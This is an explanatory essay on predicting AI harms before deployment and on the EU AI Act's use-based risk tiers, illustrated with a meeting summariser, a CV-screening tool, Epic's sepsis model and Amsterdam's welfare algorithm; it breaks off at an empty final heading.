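# Predicting the harms of AI systems before deployment, and the limits of risk tiers based on intended use

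## Why AI law tries to act before harm occurs

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) much as they regulate toys, lifts and medical devices, by setting duties that a maker must meet before releasing a product. The best-known law of this kind, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sorts AI systems into risk tiers, legal classes that run from prohibited practices down to systems with almost no duties. A system's tier depends mainly on the use its maker intends. Lawyers call rules that apply before release ex ante, and rules that apply once harm has occurred, such as liability for damages, ex post. Under ex ante rules, somebody has to judge in advance what harm a system is likely to do, and the law bases the maker's duties on that judgement.

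### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

The vocabulary of harm, hazard and risk comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under the guide, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

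Suppose a company sells a program that listens to office meetings and writes summaries. A dental practice buys it for staff meetings, but one of the dentists later starts leaving it on during consultations. The hazard is that the program sometimes omits a sentence, and a patient is exposed to this hazard if the dentist relies on the summary. The hazardous event occurs when the program omits the sentence in which a patient mentions a penicillin allergy. The harm is the allergic reaction if the dentist then prescribes penicillin. This harm may not occur, because the dentist may ask about allergies again or the pharmacist may notice the problem.

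Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it developed the system, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. The practice is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. The intended purpose is to summarise office meetings, as the company stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Recording consultations falls outside that purpose, but it is no surprise if a busy dentist does it. The Act calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* ties it to foreseeable human behaviour or to interaction with other systems. An amending regulation of 2026 did not change any of these definitions, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

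The Act took its definition of risk almost word for word from product safety, but it differs from the older ISO/IEC guide in two ways. When a supplier gives no information about a product, the guide allows intended use to be determined from generally understood patterns of usage. Under the Act, intended use depends only on what the provider has specified. The Act also covers a wider range of harms. Article 3 does not define harm, but Article 1 lists fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects, alongside health, safety and the environment. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program can therefore count as harmed without any injury to body or property.

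In safety engineering, ISO/IEC describe "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so a system can be called safe and still have hazards that nobody has thought of. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the same definitions to the most advanced AI models, adds that safety work always begins by scoping the system and its context. The company in the example did scope a context, but it included only the meeting room.

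### Expected harm as a sum

A deployment context is a combination of who uses a system, on whom, for what decision, with what data and with what checks. The expected harm of a system is a sum over all such contexts:

expected harm = Σ (number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm)

with one term in the sum for each context. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a law review article that supplies much of the legal argument below, gives the mathematician's definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by loss. Neither the Act nor the ISO/IEC guide goes that far. Both speak only of a "combination", so the multiplication is a simplification, though a useful one. Here it is for the summarising program, with invented figures for one year across all customers:

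| Context | Uses | Probability of harm per use | Severity | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office meetings | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | €5 | €500 |
| Patient consultations | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 |

The consultations make up less than 5% of the uses but about 95% of the expected harm, even though a harmful omission is one-tenth as likely there. They are also the context the manual leaves out.

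Before release, the company knows little about any of these terms. It can estimate sales but not what buyers will do with the program, so it doesn't know how often the program will be used or in which contexts. It can measure errors on its own test recordings, but these may sound nothing like a dental surgery with the drill running. The error rate also isn't the probability of harm, which depends on whether anyone checks the summary. Severity depends on who is affected and what the output is used for. The formula also needs a common unit, and putting a price in euros on an allergic reaction is contestable. An average also treats one catastrophe as equal to a large number of minor harms, and a legislator may want to treat them differently.

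### The case for acting early, and what liability does better

One reason to act before harm occurs is that some harms are irreversible, though how little is known at that stage may be a reason to wait. Damages cannot undo a death, and the Act's list of serious incidents includes deaths and "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Irreversibility is not a conclusive reason to act early, because a firm that expects to pay damages already has a reason to take care. But that deterrent works only if a court is likely to trace the harm back to the firm.

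People harmed by an AI system often cannot rely on a lawsuit afterward. Kaminski notes that the systems are opaque, expert evidence is expensive, several companies may have contributed to the product, and the harm may be latent or spread thinly over many people. One of her examples comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. American health systems and insurers used an algorithm to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Any one of those patients would probably have struggled to sue, because the program doesn't notify the people it passes over, and the pattern shows only in the records of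 many patients together. A rule about design can address the use of cost as a proxy before the algorithm scores any patients.

Firms have their own reason to want early rules. Courts build up doctrine case by case, and Matthew Scherer, whom Kaminski quotes, warned that with a new technology this "may delay the formation of industry expectations" about how judges will treat harm. The Act's opening recital gives its purpose as improving the internal market through a uniform legal framework (European Union, 2024), so part of the motive for legislating in advance is trade rather than preventing harm. A company that sells in 27 countries would rather find its duties in one text than learn them from 27 court systems, provided the text makes them clear.

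Liability still does several things better than ex ante rules. A court that hears the dental patient's claim doesn't need to estimate how often the program fails or how many surgeries use it, because by then the context is known and the injury is in the medical file. The patient gets money, which ex ante rules usually do not provide, and can hold the company to account, which Kaminski counts as a separate good. Court judgments also inform the rules by adding facts about harms that happened, including harms no regulator had listed. Ex ante rules can prevent such cases from being heard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices barred injury claims under state law.

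The two approaches can coexist, and the boundary between them is blurred. Kaminski counts recalls, revocable licences and monitoring after release as tools of risk regulation, and the AI Act provides for recalls and monitoring. But the Act mostly sorts systems into risk tiers before anyone has experience with them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

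Collingridge's example was the motor car, and Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies had grown to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on politics, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around it and obstruct control.

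Collingridge thought that better prediction had no hope of solving the problem. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost, and he accepted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that this approach still requires prediction, because a developer cannot decide how much to spend on making mistakes correctable without some idea of how bad they will be. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of a monitoring system for air pollution. He adds that few technologies are as new as the car was then. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better because they had had ordinary cars for most of a century.

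Croy seems right on both counts, and his second point makes the dilemma less severe for many AI products. The company with the summarising program could have learned a lot from the history of dictation software. Such history helps less with systems that have no close predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for the most capable general-purpose systems, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This is nearly the same problem that Collingridge described.

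### Why consequences go unforeseen

Collingridge said that early prediction fails. The sociologist Robert Merton had already argued in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, that ignorance is only one reason. People also make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. They may want the intended result so badly that they don't consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. A prediction can also change the behaviour it was about once it becomes public.

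These causes call for different remedies. If a company tests its program on office meetings and assumes it will do as well in a surgery, another reviewer might catch the error. If a company is in a hurry to launch, it has an immediate interest in not asking what dentists will do with the program, and a legal duty to consider foreseeable misuse can help by requiring the company to ask. Such a duty can't supply knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Merton added that finding things out takes time and effort, so it is sensible to accept some ignorance. A regulator has to decide how much to tolerate.

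His point about public predictions implies that it is hard to judge how accurate forecasts of harm have been. If a warning leads the provider to fix a flaw, the harm never occurs and the warning looks like a false alarm, so effective responses make forecasters seem less accurate.

### What risk regulation commits a legislator to

Kaminski accepts regulating AI through risk, and has argued for it herself, but she criticizes legislators for treating it as a neutral technique when it comes with what she calls "policy baggage". It assumes that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it. Regulation can start from other assumptions. The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive that research linked to cancer, without weighing its benefits.

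Risk regulation also favours harms that can be measured. A limit on a toxic chemical is easier to write and enforce than a requirement that a hiring program be fair, and the averages used in risk estimates tend to hide people who differ from the average. The numbers may also contain political choices. When regulators used animal studies of carcinogens to set limits for humans, they settled on a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how much caution to apply. Assigning severity values in the expected-harm formula also involves policy choices, such as how to weigh a lost job against a burned hand.

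Some of this applies less to the adopted AI Act than to the 2021 draft that Kaminski examined. She noted that even the draft banned certain uses outright, so it never fully assumed that everything would go ahead. She also criticised the draft for giving no rights to people affected by AI systems. The adopted text added a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither right entitles an injured person to compensation, so her point about compensation still holds.

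Risk regulation handles dangers that can be identified in advance better than surprises, and this is its most awkward limitation for a law built on tiers. Kaminski observes that it is predictable that AI systems will fail, but not necessarily how. Tiers based on use therefore raise two questions. The first is whether intended use tracks harm, or whether most harm comes from contexts like the dentist's, which the provider's documents never mention. The second is whether anyone can forecast the harm while the system is still easy to change. If intended use proves a poor guide, a legislator could base tiers on something else, but no choice of category will make them work if the harm can't be forecast.

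## How the EU AI Act assigns a system to a risk tier

A provider finds its system's tier by answering a series of questions before release, most of which depend on the system's intended purpose. A provider may not sell a prohibited system in the EU. If its system is high-risk, it must set up risk management, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Of the remaining providers, some only have to tell people that AI is involved, and most have almost no duties.

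The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to decide whether a system is high-risk and gives many examples. It was published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

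### A CV-screening tool, question by question

Suppose a company sells a program that helps employers fill vacancies. The program has learned from past hiring which CVs tend to succeed. It compares each new CV with the job description, gives the applicant a score out of 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can ignore the ranking.

The company first has to determine whether the program is an AI system. Article 3 defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The program meets this definition. A spreadsheet macro that deletes every applicant with less than three years' experience does not, because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote, and a recital of the Act excludes such rules from the definition. The Act would not apply to the macro, even though the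 macro could easily turn away more good applicants than the program does.

Then comes Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping images to build facial recognition databases
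- emotion recognition at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material

The last of these took effect on 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The list does not include ranking CVs.

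A system that Article 5 does not prohibit can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It does not apply to the CV program, which is stand-alone office software. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

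Annex III lists specific uses within each area, and the list is exhaustive, so a system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of those areas. In education, for example, the list includes software that monitors students for cheating during an exam but not software that checks homework for plagiarism. In lending, it includes scoring a person's credit but not a company's. The European Commission says that a company loan is still excluded when the lender assesses an owner who is personally backing it, because the company is the main beneficiary.

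For employment, Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The CV program does both. The Commission considers it enough that a system "appreciably influences" the final decision, for instance by drawing up a shortlist.

The company's last way out is Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the Annex III list if the provider intends it only for one of four kinds of task. In hiring, they might look like this:

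- **A narrow procedural task.** A program checks applicants' bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** A program tidies the wording of an interview report that the recruiter has finished.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A program searches last year's anonymised hiring records for signs of bias.
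- **A preparatory task.** A program converts all the CVs to one file format before anyone reads them.

The reasoning is that such systems do not normally have a material influence on the outcome. If a system meets one of the conditions, the provider doesn't have to prove separately that it is low-risk. The system is exempt even though, in the Commission's words, "certain risks might remain". But the Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

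None of the four fits the CV program. Its score evaluates each applicant specifically, but a preparatory task can supply only general information. Even if one did fit, the program would lose the exemption because it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as how well they will do a job. The bias search above would also lose its exemption if the program assessed the personal characteristics of the recruiters.

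The company must also check whether the transparency duties in Article 50 apply. If people interact directly with a system, its provider must make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. The CV program does none of these things, so Article 50 adds no duties to those it already has as a high-risk system.

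### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the program can move it up or down, and some changes that look important do nothing.

| Change to the CV program | Question whose answer changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It applies only rules that a person wrote | Is it an AI system? | Outside the Act |
| It infers applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews | Is the practice prohibited? | Prohibited |
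| Applicants use it themselves to improve their CVs | Is the use in Annex III? | Not high-risk |
| It only sorts CV contents into a searchable database | Does an exemption apply? | Not high-risk, but the provider must register it |
| It also chats with applicants | Do transparency duties apply? | High-risk, with transparency duties as well |
| A recruiter must approve every rejection | None | High-risk |
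| The provider splits it into three linked agents | None | High-risk as a whole |

A system can have transparency duties as well as high-risk duties, as the chat example shows. The pyramid of tiers in the Commission's overview is therefore a little misleading, because it puts transparency duties on a level below high risk.

The tier of an emotion recognition system depends on the kind of data it uses. The prohibition covers inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission says includes faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not the content of typed text. A program that guessed an applicant's mood from the wording of a cover letter would stay in the high-risk tier, even though being rejected for sounding anxious might harm the applicant just as much whichever data the program used.

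In other examples the tier follows harm fairly well. Two programs that match people with vacancies, one for jobseekers and one for an employment agency, may use the same calculation but differ in the harm they can do. The jobseeker's program is outside Annex III because only the jobseeker sees its suggestions. The agency's program is high-risk because caseworkers may rely heavily on it when they decide whom to refer to employers. A jobseeker can ignore a poor suggestion and look elsewhere, but someone the agency never refers may not find out that the vacancy existed.

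The draft also makes a sensible distinction among programs that write job descriptions. A program is exempt if it only writes up the tasks and qualifications that the recruiter supplies. If the program chooses the qualifications, it is high-risk, because qualifications help determine who gets the job. A program that learned them from past hiring could repeat past discrimination.

The line is much less convincing in an example from education. An exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating during an online test and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system on the ground that it improves the result of a completed human activity. But the supervisor has only formed a suspicion, which is not a completed activity, and the system evaluates the student's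 behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling. Under the definitions elsewhere in the draft, the exemption should probably fail. If the example stays in the final version, makers of CV software could likewise argue that their program merely confirms a recruiter's first impression.

### Human review and linked agents

The expected harm of the CV program depends partly on whether recruiters check its work, but its tier does not. The European Commission argues that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, and so does not affect whether Annex III covers the system. A provider can cite human involvement only as evidence for one of the four exemptions, for example to show that its system merely improves work a person has already finished.

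Disregarding promised human review when assigning a tier seems right as a defence against evasion. Otherwise, providers could leave the high-risk tier by adding a line to the manual requiring human approval, though they can't control whether anyone follows it. One of the draft's examples is a background-checking tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but in practice the labels heavily influence who advances. The Act also already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising oversight released a provider from all the other duties. A drawback of the rule is that even a very effective review process doesn't move a system to a lower tier.

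The Commission treats systems with several parts similarly. Suppose the company rebuilds its program as three AI agents. One extracts information from the CVs, another compares it with the job description, and the last ranks the applicants. The extraction agent would be exempt if the company sold it alone. Because the agents together influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system, and the extraction agent loses its exemption. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision on an individual case. Without this rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless.

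The rule is harder to apply when the agents come from different companies. A firm that sells only the extraction agent may not know which customers will connect it to a ranking agent. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this problem by placing the duties of a provider on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose an HR department uses the meeting summariser to compare job applicants after their interviews. The summariser's maker intended it for office meetings, so its tier doesn't change for the maker. But the HR department may have become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to write technical documentation for software that it didn't build and perhaps cannot inspect. The Act doesn't make clear how much a user must do to have "modified" a system's purpose, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article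 25.

Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known failures. But this duty disappears if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A careful lawyer will put that sentence in every manual, and the HR department will be on its own. (A similar disclaimer does not protect a provider whose marketing otherwise promotes high-risk uses.)

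### Where the provider's intention does not settle the matter

The provider's intent matters less for AI in regulated products. Article 6(1) makes such a system high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. A component qualifies as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent danger or if its failure would endanger people.

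The European Commission illustrates this with household gas appliances. An AI system that adjusts combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. An AI system that plans heating times around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a large bill. In a table comparing the two tests, the Commission rates the provider's control as high when classification depends on intention and "lower" when it depends on the consequences of failure.

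Under the July amendments, AI that a product uses solely for convenience, optimisation or similar non-safety functions no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The combustion system should still qualify. An optimiser whose failure would damage only property is a less clear case, because the general definition of a safety component still mentions property but the new rule does not.

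Annex III contains no general test of what would happen if a stand-alone program failed in a use that its provider left out of the documentation. One reason may be that engineers can trace a gas leak through an appliance with some confidence, whereas the harm from office software depends on how people use it.

The newest prohibition in Article 5 also covers more than a system's intended purpose. A provider may not sell an AI system whose purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards against such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards, so it can't avoid this ban by leaving a misuse out of the manual. The ban on deployers is narrower and applies only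 if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act can therefore apply beyond the provider's stated purpose when legislators have a specific harm in mind, but for hiring and the other Annex III uses, that purpose mostly determines the tier.

### Who checks the answer

The provider classifies its own system, and no authority approves the tier before release. National market surveillance authorities may review the classification later. They can order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can fine one that misclassified its system to avoid them. EU law treats many ordinary products in much the same way, and approving the tier of every AI system in Europe would require an enormous staff. However, providers have a financial incentive to classify their systems as not high-risk.

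According to the European Commission, providers that claim an exemption under the Act must record the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. They must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed some information from the database entry, including the summary of the provider's reasons. An employer who looks up an exempt hiring tool will therefore see which exemption the provider claimed but not why, although an authority can still ask for the full assessment.

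A provider that concludes its system is outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register or write this assessment. Authorities can therefore find doubtful exemptions in the database, but they will probably learn of a doubtful conclusion that a system is outside Annex III only from a complaint, an inspection or an incident.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It also moved AI in machines largely to the EU's machinery law, where the Commission must add matching requirements by 2 August 2028.

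The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

The start dates for the prohibitions did not change, and eight of the nine have applied since February 2025. According to the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market have four extra months to start marking AI-generated content.

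Two identical systems can also face different requirements depending on when they went on the market. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Suppose one company starts selling a CV program on 1 December 2027 and another starts selling the same kind of program on 3 December. Both programs are in the high-risk tier, but the first company can keep selling new copies without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. If the intended users include public authorities, however, it must comply by August 2030. The advantage may not last, since software companies rarely leave a design alone for long, but it gives them a reason to postpone large changes, including improvements.

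### How many systems are high-risk

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Studies in which people classified systems have found higher percentages, and many cases remained unresolved.

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 AI systems under the draft AI Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Act's wording was not yet final and there were no guidelines, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

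In a 2026 study of 628 German startups, the appliedAI Institute could classify 559, of which 25.4% were high-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 is between about 23% and about 34%, depending on how many of the other 69 are high-risk. The unclassified share is 11%, far below the 40% found in 2023. The rules may have become clearer, but a sample of startups is too different from the 2023 sample of systems to show that.

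The 25.4% can't be compared directly with the Commission's forecast, because the institute counted startups and the Commission counted applications. If 100 startups had four applications each, and 25 of the startups had exactly one high-risk application, a quarter of the startups would be high-risk but only about 6% of the applications, which is well within the forecast. Startups may also be more likely to work in hiring, health or finance than the average company that uses AI. The study is better evidence of how many young companies will have to deal with the high-risk rules than of whether the Commission's forecast was too low.

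### Use-based tiers elsewhere

Other legislators have also tied duties to use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and energy. As in the EU, a company must judge for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the science ministry to confirm its judgment. Colorado's legislature passed a similar law in 2024, then in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026 to leave time for changes. As passed, the law covered AI systems that make "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, or that are a substantial factor in them. Unlike the EU's definition, Colorado's depended on what a system does "when deployed", so a meeting summariser that an HR department used to choose between applicants could be high-risk regardless of what its maker had written in the manual.

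## How the same system does different harm in different settings

An AI system's intended purpose can be a poor guide to its harm because much of the harm depends on factors outside the software, such as the people affected, the data they supply, the decision that follows and the checks on it.

### A million summaries

Suppose customers use the meeting summariser a million times. Of those uses, 98% are on meeting notes, which is what the maker advertises it for. One in 100,000 of these leads to harm, with a severity of 1 on some common scale. The other 2% are on clinical notes, where one use in 1,000 leads to harm, with a severity of 50. These figures are invented.

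Meeting notes: 980,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 = 9.8

Clinical notes: 20,000 × 1/1,000 × 50 = 1,000

The clinical notes make up 2% of the uses and about 99% of the expected harm, but the program's risk tier is based on the use its maker advertised. Each clinical use carries 5,000 times the expected harm of a meeting use, so about 200 clinical uses in a million would account for half the total expected harm. A customer survey could easily miss a group that small, so a maker could overlook it without hiding anything.

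Hardly any of that factor of 5,000 has to come from the program. For a summary to cause harm, it must contain a mistake, the mistake must bear on something people go on to do, and nobody must catch it in time. The probability of harm per use is the product of these three probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. These figures would produce the rates above:

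| Step | Meeting notes | Clinical notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summary contains a mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| The mistake bears on a decision | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 |
| Nobody catches it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Harm per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first step depends on the data, since a dentist's surgery is noisy and drug names sound alike. The second depends on the decision that follows, because most omissions from a meeting summary don't matter, but a dentist may prescribe from a clinical note the same afternoon. The third depends on the checks. People who attended a meeting can correct the summary from memory, but the next clinician to read a patient's note probably wasn't in the room. Severity depends on the person affected, because a note that leaves out allergies is dangerous only to a patient who has one.

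If the maker tested its program on both kinds of recording, the tests would measure only the first step, where the settings differ by a factor of two. A clinic could also reduce the harm without changing the software. If patients read their summaries before leaving, and uncaught mistakes fell from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, the expected harm from clinical notes would fall from 1,000 to 100.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

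Researchers have measured some of this variation in the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score is above a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It used a standard measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised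 alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. A warning could do most good when the patient had not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 such cases among the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Part of the gap came from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined onset differently. Michigan's definition seems better for judging a warning system, because a warning is of little use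 once a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence that the setting matters. In a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients.

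Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score. The false alarm figures in the last column are approximations calculated from the error and sepsis rates they report.

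| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | False alarms per 1,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 110 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 40 |

The second version performed better than the first at every site, so the 2021 figures no longer describe the current product. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. The second version's results also differ greatly between sites. Michigan's staff would have to deal with about four times as many false alarms as MetroHealth's to catch the same share of cases. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases.

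Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients bring with them than ones that develop in hospital. Michigan and Oregon, both large specialist centres, had fewer cases that began in the emergency department. Laboratory speed also matters, because the model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients became septic in that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

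Accuracy can vary as much within one organisation. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole hospital encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

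Some systems are less sensitive to their setting. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine services of one hospital and found that machine-learning models stayed more accurate across them than scores with fixed rules. The sepsis studies measured accuracy rather than deaths or injuries, so they cover only part of the expected-harm formula. How staff respond to the alerts could widen or narrow the differences between hospitals.

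In the EU, a model like Epic's would probably count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and so be high-risk in every hospital. That tier seems right, but it doesn't reflect the differences between Michigan and MetroHealth.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

A provider that takes great care before release can still misjudge how its system will behave in use. Amsterdam's welfare department wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to pick out benefit applications that deserved investigation. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the model learned from historical data and used 15 data points about each application. It labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result.

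Amsterdam took far more precautions than some other authorities. It consulted a council of citizens on the design, as Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) records, and tested the model for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

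Amsterdam found bias when it tested Smart Check, revised the model, and then tried it on live applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Officials had believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, but the pilot convinced them that the system was neither fair nor effective enough.

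Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* later gave the model more outside scrutiny than most systems get. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on real applicants, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned aggregate results.

Past records are a weak basis for this kind of forecast. They show only what investigators found among the people they chose to investigate, and the next applicants may differ from the last. Adjusting a model until it treats groups equally in old data doesn't guarantee equal treatment of new applicants. Amsterdam's precautions did at least let the city find the problem before adopting the system permanently, because it had planned a limited trial and was willing to stop.

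### Medical advice from products that are not medical devices

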